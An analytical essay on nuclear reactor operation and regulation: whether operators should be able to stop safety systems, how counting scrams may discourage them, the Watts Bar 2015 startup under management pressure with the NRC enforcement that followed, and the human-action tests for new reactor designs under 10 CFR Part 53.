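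Locks are meant to prevent deliberate bypasses. After Chernobyl, Soviet authorities prohibited bypassing the emergency protection of an RBMK at power and introduced a two-key system for the bypass. Chernobyl's operators already used keys to change some settings, so locks weren't new. A second key helps if a second person holds it and is willing to refuse to use it. The chief engineer had approved the test run on the night of the accident, and the procedures allowed most of the blocks on protection, so a second keyholder would probably have agreed to them.

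### Thirty minutes without help

Some countries try to make early intervention by operators unnecessary. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a reactor's safety systems to cope for about 30 minutes without help from the operators. The ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, explains that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand what is happening.

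The figure is a design convention. ONR did not derive it from measurements of how long operators take to think, and a particular fault may call for more time. ONR counts the time from when the control room learns that a safety system is needed, while the association of Western European regulators counts from the fault itself. IAEA guidance gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

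Under this practice, operators may still scram the reactor or start a pump in the first minute, but the designer can't rely on them to do so when showing that the plant is safe. Designers of new plants have to meet the standard as far as is reasonably practicable, and owners of older plants can argue for exceptions.

ONR also accepts that some simple stops don't need half an hour. Its example is a crane driver who is already at the controls, gets a clear alarm, and can respond safely to any fault by stopping the crane. A manual trip at a setpoint is close to this, unlike deciding how much water a leaking reactor needs.

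Half an hour of uninterrupted injection would have put about 30,000 gallons of water into Three Mile Island's cooling system. The Davis-Besse crew isolated their leak within half an hour, but isolating the leak at Three Mile Island took more than two hours. A crew there that still trusted the pressurizer level might therefore have turned down the pumps as soon as the half hour ended.

### Should operators be able to start protection but not stop it?

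ONR's principles go further than the 30-minute rule. They call for a design in which operators can start safety functions but "cannot negate a correct safety system action". During the first 30 minutes, operators should be unable to disable or turn down a working safety system while a protection signal still requires it.

As with trips and restarts, one mistake is worse than the other, because wrongly stopping protection can destroy the core, while starting it needlessly usually just wastes money. Operators with excellent intentions can still misjudge which situation they are in, so better discipline wouldn't remove the risk.

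The word "correct" is the problem. Suppose a faulty sensor keeps signaling that the reactor needs water when it doesn't. The system appears to be working, and the operators can't reduce the flow while the plant fills up. The crew at Three Mile Island believed they were in something like this position. European regulators also require that a protection system not prevent operators from taking correct actions, but a designer can't build a system that allows overrides only when the operators are right.

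Sometimes a crew has to interrupt protection for it to work. At Browns Ferry in 1980, the operators had to reset the scram so that the blocked pipes could drain before they tried again. A control that held the first scram in place would have left the rods stuck. ONR lets operators act when a safety system has failed. It also exempts severe accidents, in which crews may have to use equipment in ways that nobody planned.

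A better rule would let operators stop injection only when more than one kind of reading supported it. At Three Mile Island the pressurizer level was high but the pressure was falling. If operators could have cut the injection only when both were satisfactory, the pumps would have stayed on. In a false alarm with normal pressure and plenty of water, the same rule would have let them stop the pumps. The rule requires designers to foresee the misleading combination of readings. Engineers had foreseen this one more than a year before the accident, so the obstacle was getting someone to act on their work.

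The argument for a ban on stopping protective actions is strongest for the scram, since a crew seldom has an urgent reason to pull the rods back out. It is much weaker for cooling, which somebody has to adjust for days as the decay heat falls.

Chernobyl undermines the other half of the argument, the assumption that starting protection is safe. The operator there was free to press the scram button, but the reactor's design made pressing it dangerous. Operators still shouldn't hesitate before a scram, because no one in that control room could have worked out the danger in time. The designers had to remove that danger. After the accident, they replaced the rods with ones that left no water column at the bottom, cut the full insertion time from 18 seconds to 12, and added 24 fast rods that act within 2.5 seconds. Engineers had proposed longer absorbers and a separate fast shutdown system before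 1986.

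## Does counting scrams discourage operators from ordering them?

In a reactor without Chernobyl's design flaw, a needless scram mostly costs money. A 1,000-megawatt plant produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so at $40 per megawatt-hour, its owner loses $960,000 in sales for each day it is shut down. Operators also know that the industry and the NRC count scrams. Since the 1980s, industry leaders have warned that the NRC's count could make an operator hesitate before ordering a scram that the reactor needs. The warning is plausible, but the public record of the dispute contains no confirmed case of this happening.

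### When is a scram worth its cost?

Let $p$ be the probability that running on will cause an accident that a scram would prevent, $L$ the cost of that accident, and $C$ the cost of a needless scram. Running on then has an expected cost of $pL$. A scram is the cheaper choice, on average, when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If an accident would cost $10 billion and a scram costs one lost day, or $960,000, the threshold is $960,000 divided by $10 billion, or about 1 in 10,000. A company whose operators scrammed unnecessarily 10,000 times and prevented one such accident would still come out slightly ahead.

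| Output lost | $1 billion accident | $10 billion accident | $100 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Three days | 1 in 350 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 35,000 |

The $1 billion column is close to the low estimate for Three Mile Island, where very little radioactive iodine escaped. An accident that contaminated the surrounding land would belong in a column further to the right.

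The threshold falls if the reactor is likely to trip anyway. Suppose there's a 90% chance that the protection system will trip it within a few minutes. A manual scram then costs an extra day's output only in the other 10% of cases, so its expected cost is $96,000 and the threshold drops to about 1 in 100,000. Many real decisions are like this, because operators usually think about scramming when a reading is already heading for its setpoint.

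A scram also strains the plant, which raises the threshold for ordering one. Temperatures and pressures change quickly, and the crew has to depend on equipment that may have been standing idle. In an October 1989 letter, the NRC counted 43 cases since January 1984 in which the protection system scrammed a reactor without good reason and an equipment failure or human error then complicated the recovery. INPO, the industry's own assessment body, had traced 22% of automatic scrams in 1984 and 1985 to the protection system itself, or about one per reactor each year. With roughly 90 reactors running, the 43 complicated cases were a minority of such scrams.

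If the scram itself has a probability $s$ of causing the accident, the rule becomes

$$p > \frac{C}{L} + s$$

The NRC's count doesn't give a value for $s$, because a complicated recovery is much less serious than a damaged core. If $s$ were one in a million, for example, the threshold would rise only from 96 to 97 in a million. The risk of scramming would have to approach 1 in 10,000 to change the decision much.

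These are the company's interests. The operator at the panel doesn't pay for the lost output and wouldn't bear most of the harm from an accident. Suppose an operator thinks that being blamed for a missed scram would be 100 times worse than being blamed for a needless one. That operator's personal threshold is 1 in 100, a hundred times higher than the company's. The ratio is invented, but it illustrates how a scram count could discourage scrams even if no money depended on it, simply by making a needless one more embarrassing.

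### INPO's objection

The nuclear industry counted scrams itself before it objected to the NRC counting them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies had created to assess their own plants, began work on performance indicators in 1980. By 1985 it had a common set that included unplanned automatic scrams, and it was asking companies to set goals for 1990. In June 1988 INPO told chief executives that progress on scrams, thermal efficiency and radioactive waste was saving the industry an estimated $900 million a year.

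INPO's president, Zack Pate, worried about the regulator using the same figures to pressure plants. In *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*, Taylor (1989) passed Pate's latest complaint to the NRC's commissioners and attached several earlier ones. In July 1985, Pate had written that cutting needless scrams without ever losing a necessary one was "a delicate matter". He wrote that no operator should feel concern about starting a scram that the operator thought was warranted.

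In a September 1989 letter, Pate reported that INPO had gone through 61 recent NRC assessments of plants and found automatic scrams mentioned in 37 of them. In one, the NRC told managers to pay more attention to reducing trips. In another, it treated a drop from ten scrams over the two previous assessment periods to one as a significant improvement. Pate compared this to an aviation regulator pressing pilots to take off.

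He also reported that operators at several plants had been slow to scram since early 1988, but conceded that nobody could attribute the delays directly to NRC pressure. Even if counting scrams had contributed, it would be hard to tell whether operators were responding to the NRC's count or to the goals their own companies had set with INPO's encouragement. Crews can also scram late for unrelated reasons, as at Hanbit 1.

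INPO had better evidence about maintenance. At one station, workers became reluctant to report faults after an NRC regional office pressed for a smaller backlog of repair jobs. When INPO's evaluators visited, an exceptionally large share of the defects they found were missing from the plant's repair system. The pressure to shrink the backlog had made it a less accurate record of the plant's condition.

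### The NRC's answer

The NRC replied that it knew of no company that had acted unsafely because of the agency's indicators. It told INPO to report any such case to the NRC and the plant's senior managers. It also pointed out that the industry itself celebrated low scram counts. A magazine from the industry's training academy had recently run a cover article called "Stopping Scrams", about a plant whose scram reduction program had won an award from the American Nuclear Society.

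But the agency acknowledged that its staff had independently found companies manipulating maintenance indicators, especially where the companies had set goals and compared plants. It also acknowledged that it had left manual scrams out of its indicator program "in order not to create a hesitancy to scram". So the NRC accepted that a count could influence an operator, although it denied that its own count had done so.

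The NRC refused to stop tracking manual scrams altogether. At Salem, investigating a manual scram had revealed that the automatic trip had failed. Reviews of manual scrams also helped it find crews that had waited too long to scram.

Counting only automatic scrams created another problem, because a crew could improve its figures by tripping the reactor by hand just before the protection system did. The NRC had seen one possible instance. This would distort the statistics, but it would do little harm to the reactor and might even shut it down a few seconds sooner. Counting manual scrams as well removes that temptation, but it may tempt operators to hold off on a manual scram, which was INPO's worry.

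### The count changes in 2000

On April 2, 2000, the NRC replaced its old plant assessments with the Reactor Oversight Process, which combines inspections with numerical indicators that companies report voluntarily. One indicator covers all unplanned scrams, manual ones included:

$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{scrams in the last four quarters}}{\text{hours critical in the same period}} \times 7{,}000$$

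The 7,000 hours represent a year of operation at about 80% availability. According to the NRC's *Changes to the Unplanned Scram and Unplanned Scram with Loss of Normal* (2000), no score is calculated for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours, because a single scram could take it past the first threshold. This implies a threshold of about three scrams per 7,000 critical hours. A reactor that ran for 8,000 hours and scrammed three times would score 2.6, and a fourth scram would raise the score to 3.5.

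Passing the first threshold turns an indicator from green to white and brings extra inspection. When a related indicator turned white for Unit 1 at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, the NRC sent an inspector to review the company's analysis of its scrams and what it had done to correct the causes.

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry in Washington, wrote to the NRC on March 13, less than three weeks before the new system began. It asked the agency not to count manual scrams, so that operators would have no reason to avoid them. The commissioners replied in their votes on the new system, which the agency published with *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000).

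All five commissioners voted to start on time with manual scrams in the count. Richard Meserve, the chairman, noted that NEI's representative hadn't raised the matter at a public meeting a few days before the letter, and that companies seemed to disagree about whether the problem was real, but he still wanted a quick review. Jeffrey Merrifield had raised the question a year earlier, and NEI, the NRC's staff and the Union of Concerned Scientists had all told him that manual and automatic scrams were equivalent in risk. Neither they nor the plant managers he met on his visits had expressed concern about side effects.

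Nils Diaz was more sympathetic to the objection. He supported Merrifield's approach but warned the staff against restricting operators' safety actions "by just the counting of manual scrams", and wanted attention on the reasons for each scram. He added that companies were responsible for safe operation whatever the indicators showed.

The industry raised the matter again in May, when the heads of NEI, INPO and the World Association of Nuclear Operators wrote jointly to Meserve about manual scrams. Vietti-Cook (2000) acknowledged the letter on the commission's behalf. Pate, by then chairman of the world association, was one of the three signatories. He had written his first letter on the subject fifteen years earlier.

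The new indicator gave most crews little direct reason to avoid a scram. American reactors scrammed 92 times in 2000, or about 0.9 times each. If scrams were spread at random, roughly 1 reactor in 16 would have three or more in a year, which would put it within one scram of an extra inspection or already past that point. At half the scram rate, the figure would be about 1 in 90. The indicator could discourage other crews only if operators disliked adding any scram to the count, even the first.

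### The six-month pilot

An NRC and industry task force drafted a different indicator to see whether it would work better. The first draft, in Spector (2000), *Reactor Oversight Process Initial Implementation Public Meeting*, counted rapid shutdowns of any kind. A shutdown was rapid if the chain reaction stopped within 30 minutes of the crew identifying the problem. By October, the definition had changed to within 15 minutes of the crew or the plant starting the shutdown.

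Under the existing indicator, a crew could avoid a count by driving the rods in quickly instead of using the trip switch. The substitute would treat both actions alike, so the crew would gain nothing by avoiding the switch. But it would still count a manual scram in response to a fault, and it could reward a crew that should have scrammed for taking longer than 15 minutes to shut down, because the slower shutdown wouldn't be counted.

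Companies tested the substitute measure at 21 reactors from October 2000 through March 2001 and reported the same eight scrams under both measures. The NRC's *Results of the Pilot Test of the Proposed Changes to the Unplanned* (2002) also describes a check against all 92 scrams of 2000. NRC staff judged that companies would probably not have reported 13 of them, or about 14%, under the new definition. A simple clarification of the definition would have captured six of the 13, but the working group couldn't find one for the other seven.

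The pilot also tested a companion indicator for scrams in which the plant loses its normal way of removing heat. Past rates suggested the pilot plants would have 2.42 such events in six months. They reported two under the revised definition and none under the existing one, even though both events should have counted. The NRC therefore adopted the revised definition of lost heat removal and kept the rest of the old system.

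In March 2002 the agency announced that it would keep counting both manual and automatic scrams. The substitute missed events and was harder to report accurately. The agency also found that the substitute did not resolve the original concern about operators avoiding a "hit" and would probably increase any potential for side effects.

The pilot gave good evidence about how the two ways of counting compare, but it could not have shown whether anyone had held back from a scram. Both measures recorded only shutdowns that happened, so neither would include a scram that an operator decided against. The NRC also kept assessing the pilot plants by the old indicator and set no thresholds for the new one, so crews had the same incentives as before. With only eight scrams, perhaps three of them manual, even a large change in behavior would have been hard to see.

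A more useful study would start with events in which the plant's condition called for a manual scram and measure how long each crew took to act. Researchers could then compare crews that were one scram short of a threshold with crews that were further from it, and compare the years before and after April 2000. The study would have to include events that ended without a scram, because those cases matter most.

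### Fewer scrams

American reactors scram far less often than they did in 1980. The table combines figures from INPO and the NRC, which didn't always count the same things.

| Period | Scrams | Which scrams |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1982 | 5.5 per reactor each year | Automatic |
| 1984–1985 | 4.4 per reactor each year | Unplanned automatic |
| 1988 | 2.3 per reactor (projected in August) | Unplanned automatic |
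| 1998–1999 | 178 in two years | 111 automatic and 67 manual, at power |
| 2000 | 92 | All reported scrams |
| 2020–2024 | About half the yearly average for 2000–2004 | All |

The differences in definition have caused confusion before. In 1984 an NRC official gave an average of 6.5 scrams per plant for 1983, which made performance look worse than in 1982. Pate replied that the figure counted manual trips and start-up tests along with automatic scrams, and that the automatic rate had fallen.

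By 1998 and 1999, the automatic scram rate had fallen to about 0.5 per reactor each year, roughly a tenth of the rate at the start of the 1980s. The latest figures, from King's (2026) review *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, run through 2024 and show a slight rise at the end of the period. The closure of several reactors over those 25 years explains only a small part of the decline.

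Manual scrams made up 37.6% of all scrams in 1998 and 1999, according to a summary that accompanied the task force's first draft. This figure predates the indicator that the industry complained about, so it is more useful as a baseline than as evidence of the indicator's effect.

Hesitation alone is a poor explanation for the long decline in scrams. If operators hesitate while a reactor's condition worsens, the protection system will usually trip the reactor, and the event will be recorded as an automatic scram instead of a manual one. Widespread hesitation should therefore increase the number of automatic scrams, but that number fell steeply between 1980 and 1999. Companies had also been working on the causes of scrams, such as unreliable feedwater systems. Of the 178 scrams in 1998 and 1999, 120 began with equipment outside the reactor's own systems, such as turbines, condensers and feedwater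 pumps.

A small amount of reluctance could still go unnoticed in the totals. Crews ordered about 34 manual scrams a year in 1998 and 1999. If they had held back from one in every 20 that they should have ordered, the yearly count would have been lower by about two, while chance alone would typically move it up or down by about six. The trend would not reveal the missing scrams, although any one of them might have been important.

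The share of scrams that are manual would be a more sensitive measure than the total, but it's still ambiguous. It might fall because operators had become reluctant to scram, or because plants had fixed the slow-developing faults that people are good at catching. It might rise because operators had become more cautious, or because they were scramming manually before the protection system could, to avoid recording an automatic scram.

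Other safety records are somewhat reassuring. King found that the yearly number of accident precursors (events or equipment failures that raised a reactor's risk enough to meet a set standard) had fallen by about 60% since 2000. If crews often kept the reactor running through serious trouble instead of scramming, one would expect more of these events. The count is a rough guide, though, because a crew may delay a scram without causing a precursor.

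The NRC's use of these trends gives the industry another reason to want few scrams. King cited the decline, along with other evidence of better performance, in recommending changes that would help cut direct inspection hours by 38%. A regulator that relaxes its oversight when scrams become rarer needs some confidence that operators are still ordering scrams when they should. Inspectors can check this in part by reviewing individual events, including how promptly the crew acted.

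### The 2026 proposal

The companion indicator from the pilot kept causing arguments about definitions, and the NRC later replaced it with "unplanned scrams with complications". This counts scrams in which something else also goes wrong. In April 2026 NEI proposed abolishing the replacement.

In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, Riti (2026) argues mainly that the indicator for unplanned scrams with complications is redundant. These scrams already appear in the count of all unplanned scrams, and NRC inspectors follow up every unplanned scram anyway. The NRC could not tie the number of scrams with complications to the risk of core damage, so it set the indicator's single threshold by looking for plants that stood out from the rest. Companies also struggle to apply the indicator's definition, which accounted for four of the eight formal requests for clarification of the indicators since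 2022. The definition fits poorly with newer designs such as the AP1000, whose safety systems work differently.

The case has some force, since a rule that needs so much interpretation takes up time that inspectors could spend on the event. Riti mentions another argument, about operators, only as part of the history of the earlier indicator. Complications such as the loss of feedwater are among the best reasons to scram, so an indicator that adds a second mark against the plant in those conditions discourages operators from scramming when they have the most reason to, even if the effect is small.

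In 2000, NEI tried to have manual scrams left out of the NRC's count. It no longer asks for this, and its argument for dropping the complications indicator relies on the NRC continuing to count all scrams, including manual ones.

At a public meeting on April 23, the NRC acknowledged receiving the proposal (Benney, 2026, *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*). By then the agency had dropped its plan to revise all the indicators together and was considering them case by case. The NRC's *ROP Task Force FAQ/Whitepaper Log* (2026) listed the proposal as "Under Review" that day, and its *ROP Bi-Monthly* (2026) lists the proposal's status on the agenda again for July 23. If the agency accepts the proposal, a manual scram will still count toward the plant's total.

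## What happens when managers press the control room to keep going?

Pressure from managers can discourage caution more directly than counting scrams does. On November 11, 2015, managers at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee pressed operators to continue starting up Unit 1, a pressurized water reactor, after a maintenance outage. The operators doubted they could control the water level if they continued. The shift manager shared their doubts but gave way, and the crew lost control of the level for more than an hour.

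The dispute at Watts Bar was about whether to take the next step in a startup. The chain reaction had not yet restarted, so there was nothing to scram. The case still bears on operators' independence, because a shift manager with a senior license and the whole crew's support yielded to people outside the control room.

Pressure from managers is probably more likely to sway a crew during a startup than to stop an operator from tripping the reactor. Managers can argue for hours about a startup, and the crew has to keep saying no, whereas one operator can trip a reactor before anyone has time to object. Watts Bar involved a startup, so it is only indirect evidence about what a crew would do in an emergency.

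### The startup

Water expands as it warms, so a crew heating up a pressurized water reactor has to drain some of it. Otherwise the water level rises in the pressurizer, the tank whose level readings misled the operators at Three Mile Island. Engineers call this draining "letdown". Watts Bar had a normal letdown line, a smaller backup called excess letdown, and a route through the residual heat removal system, which cools the reactor while it is shut down.

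The NRC's *Office of Investigations Report No. 2-2016-042 and Apparent Violations* (2020) gives the fullest account of the day. It lists preliminary charges, several of which the agency later dropped, but the agency's final decision repeated the main facts about the startup.

Overnight, workers took the normal line out of service to repair a valve. A safety restriction barred the crew from heating the reactor above 200°F (93°C) until the repair was finished. The night crew stayed below that temperature, and the outgoing shift manager told the incoming one that this was because the line was out of service. But at 9:38 a.m. the new shift manager recorded that the plant had met all the requirements for going higher. Sixteen minutes later, the reactor passed 200°F. The NRC eventually attributed this to a mistake, not deliberate misconduct.

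The next scheduled task was a leak test, which required the crew to close the route through the residual heat removal system and leave only the backup line, excess letdown, to drain water. No one on the crew thought this was a good idea. None of the operators had ever heated up the reactor that way or trained for it, and they didn't know how much water the backup line would drain.

The managers and other staff coordinating shutdown work in the outage control center (OCC) wanted to go ahead. The plant's operations director, who was working there, later said that "the whole OCC team was pushing to move forward" and that the plant manager and the site vice president knew about the plan and favored it. The director had an obvious reason to spread the blame, but the NRC also concluded that site management had known what the OCC staff wanted.

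One employee saw the operations director tell the shift manager to close the route as soon as possible. The shift manager wanted to wait until the normal line was back. The director challenged this, and the shift manager eventually told the crew to proceed.

Over the next 80 minutes, the pressurizer level rose from about 45% to 79%. The operators tried drawing steam from the steam generators and reducing the flow of water to the coolant pumps' seals, but the level kept rising. At 2:19 p.m. they reopened the route they had closed, which brought the level back under control before the high-level alarm sounded. If the level had kept rising at the same average rate, the gauge would have reached 100% about 50 minutes later.

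The procedure required the operators to start a pump before they used that route again, but they left it off. The shift manager and the unit supervisor said they wanted to avoid cooling the reactor back below 200°F, although the shift manager accepted that this would have done no harm. It looks as if the crew was still trying to protect the progress of the startup while recovering from the problem it had caused.

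That afternoon the shift manager emailed other senior operators, telling them to "never let anyone talk you into" closing that route while the normal line is out of service. The manager joked that prudent action had saved the crew "an all-expense paid trip to Atlanta", where the NRC has its regional office.

The operations director said that waiting for the repair would have delayed the schedule by six hours at most. Lost output at a 1,000-megawatt plant costs $960,000 a day, so six hours would cost $240,000.

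### Who had to prove what?

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned company that runs Watts Bar, had a written procedure telling operators to "stop when unsure", but managers had taught them something different. Numerous operators reported that they had to show a scheduled operation was unsafe or prohibited by the procedures before they could stop or delay it, according to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2020). The agency attributed the weakness in operations and decision-making directly to the site vice president and the plant manager.

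These two standards lead to opposite decisions when nobody knows what will happen. The crew couldn't prove that excess letdown would fail, because none of them had tried it. Their ignorance was a reason to stop under the written procedure, but it left them with no grounds for stopping under the managers' standard.

The crew could have met the managers' standard that morning, because the restriction on the valve repair prohibited the plant from going above 200°F. If the shift manager had noticed it, nobody would have needed to argue about how well excess letdown worked. As at Hanbit 1, a definite rule gave no protection because the people in charge didn't apply it.

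TVA's managers could also change the procedures. On November 9, two days before the startup problem, the crew needed to create a pocket of steam in the pressurizer. The procedure required them to "raise" the coolant to between 135 and 160°F first, but work on the reactor vessel was holding it at about 111°F. The manager in charge of shift operations had a procedure writer change the wording from "raise" to "initiate" a heat-up, so the crew could continue without waiting for the coolant to reach the required temperature.

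The company processed this as a minor editorial change, so it did not get a fuller technical review. The same manager requested the change, served as its independent reviewer and gave final approval. The manager admitted that the purpose was to stay on schedule. The NRC later rated the violation as having very low safety significance. Still, the episode shows a weakness in any duty to stop that exists only in company procedures, since a manager under pressure may be able to reword it.

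### What the company told investigators

The control room log contained no record of the rise in the pressurizer level or how the crew had stopped it. In late November, the NRC heard about possible violations. On December 11, its senior resident inspector, who worked at the plant, gave TVA a list of questions, including why the crew had opened and closed the valves on the residual heat removal route.

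By the next day, a senior operator had looked up the plant data and sent a manager an accurate explanation. The written answer the inspector received on December 14 left out the rising water level. It said one reason for opening the valves was to allow the repair on the normal line, although that repair had started hours earlier.

On December 18, the shift manager told NRC investigators that nobody had raised concerns, that the operators hadn't pushed back much, and that nobody outside the control room had influenced the decision. But in emails, and in later interviews with people outside the NRC, the shift manager described being talked into going ahead, said it was really senior management's decision, and acknowledged not having told the NRC this. The NRC gave no motive for the false statements. The shift manager may have feared retaliation or been embarrassed about giving in.

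TVA's internal review also shifted blame toward the control room. A draft held both the control room and the outage control center responsible for the decision. The final version blamed the control room for the poor decision and faulted the center only for failing to recognize or challenge it, even though the center had been urging the crew to keep going.

The NRC initially treated the written answer, the internal review and three other sets of company statements as apparent violations. TVA replied that its staff had been forthright and had relied on the best information they had at the time. The NRC closed all five without finding a violation, and its published *Summary of Resolution of Apparent Violations* doesn't explain why.

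### The letter of March 2016

Before the investigation was finished, the NRC sent TVA a letter titled *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns*, dated March 23, 2016. It told TVA that operators at Watts Bar did not feel free to raise safety concerns because they feared retaliation. The NRC also had information that people outside the control room had unduly influenced licensed operators, and that this had affected how they ran the plant. It worried that management was undermining the senior operators' responsibility for directing the work.

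The agency said in the same letter that it had not identified any serious safety violation. It was concerned about what the crew might do next time, when a wrong decision could have worse consequences than a few hours of recovery.

TVA accepted the finding. In its *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016), the company said it had told the outage control center and the operations staff that the control room has the final say over plant operations. It put a new site vice president in charge of Watts Bar, moved the previous one to a planning job with the title of senior site vice president, and arranged for independent observers in the control room and the outage center.

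Restating the operators' authority was probably necessary but unlikely to be enough, because the procedure had already told them to stop when unsure. They also needed to believe that using the authority wouldn't hurt them, and a year later many employees still didn't. *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017) summarized a report by TVA's inspector general, which found that 75% of the staff in the employee concerns program, where workers were supposed to take their concerns, feared retaliation for speaking up.

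The inspector general also found that management had improperly influenced an investigation that TVA presented as independent. Program staff wrote its executive summary and replaced the phrase "chilled work environment" with "degraded work environment". None of TVA's 51 planned corrective actions concerned its upper management. By December 2019, NRC inspectors were reporting continued progress at Watts Bar.

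### From twelve charges to one fine

The NRC finished its investigation in May 2019 and listed 12 apparent violations in March 2020, 11 of them potentially deliberate. After a closed conference with TVA that July, it concluded that five of the 12 weren't violations and that two were minor enough for routine handling. In November it cited TVA for the remaining five and proposed fines totaling $903,471.

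TVA contested much of this the following month. In July 2021, the NRC upheld all five violations but cut the total penalty to $303,471 (*Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty*, 2021).

| Violation | Fine proposed in 2020 | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing the startup when unsure | None | None |
| Reopening the drain route without starting the pump | $300,000, shared with the next row | None |
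| Leaving the event out of the log | Shared with the row above | None |
| Giving investigators false information | $303,471 | $303,471 |
| Rewording the startup procedure as an editorial change | $300,000 | None |

The NRC made the reductions because it no longer thought it had enough evidence that the staff had deliberately broken the pump procedure, left the event out of the log, or misused the editorial process. It kept its finding, which TVA didn't dispute, that the shift manager had knowingly misled investigators. The fine for misleading them would have been $480,000, but the law capped the penalty for a one-day violation.

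So the only fine was for what the shift manager said five weeks after the startup. The NRC found that people in the outage center had urged the shift manager to continue so as to keep to the schedule, but it waived a fine for the decision to continue because the violation wasn't willful and TVA had taken corrective action. A company looking only at the fines would see a reason to tell investigators the truth, but little new reason to stop pressing its crews.

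### What a personal license adds

#### A ground for refusal

The most useful result for operators was the NRC's conclusion that TVA's "stop when unsure" instruction was legally binding. TVA had put the instruction in a written procedure for work that affects safety, and federal quality assurance rules require a company to follow such procedures. In its *Evaluation of Violations After TVA Response*, the NRC therefore rejected TVA's argument that the instruction was a general principle of good safety culture, which the agency had promised not to enforce as a rule.

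TVA's objection had some merit, because being unsure is a state of mind and a regulator could use hindsight to claim that almost any crew should have had doubts. At Watts Bar the evidence was unusually good, since the operators had said at the time that they were unsure. They could not cite the ruling, which came more than five years later, but an operator in the same position today can tell a manager that going ahead would violate a binding procedure, as well as being unwise.

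#### Personal liability

In November 2020, the NRC announced that it had also cited two managers and a plant operator individually, but announced no fine or license suspension for any of them (NRC, 2020). Two licensed operators who had been on duty received citations under their own licenses for continuing when they were unsure, and the NRC accepted that neither had acted willfully.

The NRC can also penalize unlicensed managers, but mainly for deliberate misconduct. Licensed operators can also be held responsible for honest mistakes and fairly small lapses. In 2024, for example, the agency cited a reactor operator at the Donald C. Cook plant in Michigan for returning to licensed work without completing a plant tour and reviewing all the shift handover procedures, according to the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals*.

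This gives operators a personal reason to refuse an order that would break the rules. "I could lose my license" may also be easier to say to a superior than "I think you're wrong". But at Watts Bar, the people who gave in to the pressure faced more of the risk than those who applied it. Liability may also have made the crew less candid afterwards. The shift manager's joke about Atlanta suggests the crew was already thinking about the regulator that afternoon, when an honest log entry would have drawn the regulator's attention.

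#### A regulator on site

The resident inspector's job doesn't depend on operators having personal licenses, but the two complement each other. The inspector can question people who are individually accountable to the agency, compare their answers with the plant's data, and refer discrepancies to investigators. At Watts Bar, the inspector's questions led to the first written explanations of an event that was missing from the log.

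None of this helped the shift manager during the argument with the operations director. Inspectors don't approve each step of a startup, and the NRC learned of the problem weeks later. An on-site inspector is most useful before an event if operators feel safe bringing them concerns, and many operators at Watts Bar were afraid to raise any.

### What stays with the employer

The company still decides a licensed operator's pay, shifts and promotions. A manager who resents a delay can punish the operator without openly overruling them. The operator may miss the next promotion, and it will be hard to prove why.

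Federal rules forbid companies from punishing employees for raising safety concerns, but enforcement is slow and uncertain. In August 2020, in a separate case, the NRC proposed fining TVA $606,942 over its treatment of two former employees who had complained of a chilled work environment. One worked at Sequoyah, another TVA plant in Tennessee, and the other had a corporate role. According to the NRC's *2020 Reactor Actions*, a licensing director filed a formal complaint against both on the same day in March 2018. The Sequoyah employee went on paid leave that May and resigned in August. In January 2019, after an investigation, TVA's vice president of regulatory affairs played a significant role in the decision to put the corporate employee on leave and fire them.

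The NRC also barred the vice president from NRC-licensed work for five years. A licensing board then set aside the ban's immediate effect, and the fine was still under review at the end of 2020, according to the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report*. The Sequoyah employee had resigned more than two years earlier.

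## Do new reactor designs still need someone with the duty to stop them?

Pressure on operators matters less if a reactor stays safe whatever they do. New federal rules, 10 CFR Part 53, let companies license plants on that basis. Operators at every plant licensed this way must still have a means of shutting the reactor down immediately. At some of these plants, however, the safety analysis no longer depends on operators using it, and operator licenses are much easier to get.

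The rules took effect on April 29, 2026, according to the NRC's *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10* (2026). The NRC's *Part 53*, a summary of the final version, presents them as an optional alternative to the older rules, open to reactors of any type and size. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposes another route, Part 57, for very small reactors, with its own provisions on operators.

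### Five tests

Part 53 divides plants by whether they need people to act during an accident. It calls plants that do "interaction-dependent-mitigation facilities" and plants that don't "self-reliant-mitigation facilities". A plant belongs to the dependent class unless the NRC finds, when it approves the operating license, that the design passes five tests. The eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026), from the online edition of the federal regulations, sets them out:

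1. The plant meets its safety criteria, including limits on radiation dose, without relying on anyone to limit an accident.
2. A probabilistic risk assessment (a study of how likely different accidents are and what they would do), another systematic study of risk, or a combination of the two shows that the plant can handle the events analyzed without human action.
3. The designer's division of work between people, machines and the plant's own physics leaves no safety function dependent on a person.
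4. The plant responds to accidents using only features that a credible human error can't disable and that don't need manual operation when equipment fails.
5. The plant has adequate defense in depth, meaning several layers of protection, without any important human action.

Salem and Three Mile Island Unit 2 would both have failed, Salem because it needed a manual trip and Three Mile Island because its operators could turn down the emergency pumps.

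The NRC received 915 comments on the proposed rules, and several commenters wanted easier tests. NEI, the industry group, suggested that a plant qualify if it could go 72 hours, or seven days, without help. It argued that few designs would pass a test with no time limit. The NRC (2026) refused because an arbitrary period wouldn't show that the plant had reached a safe end state. The NRC's test is stricter than Britain's convention, which lets designers count on operators after 30 minutes.

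Tom Gurdziel, a commenter who gave no affiliation, asked the NRC to add digital software and controls to the accepted protections against human error. The NRC refused that too, because it wanted very robust protection, such as inherent design features. But it told another commenter, Romney Duffey, that a plant could use automation to meet the tests. So a plant may rely on software, but having it isn't enough to pass the human-error test.

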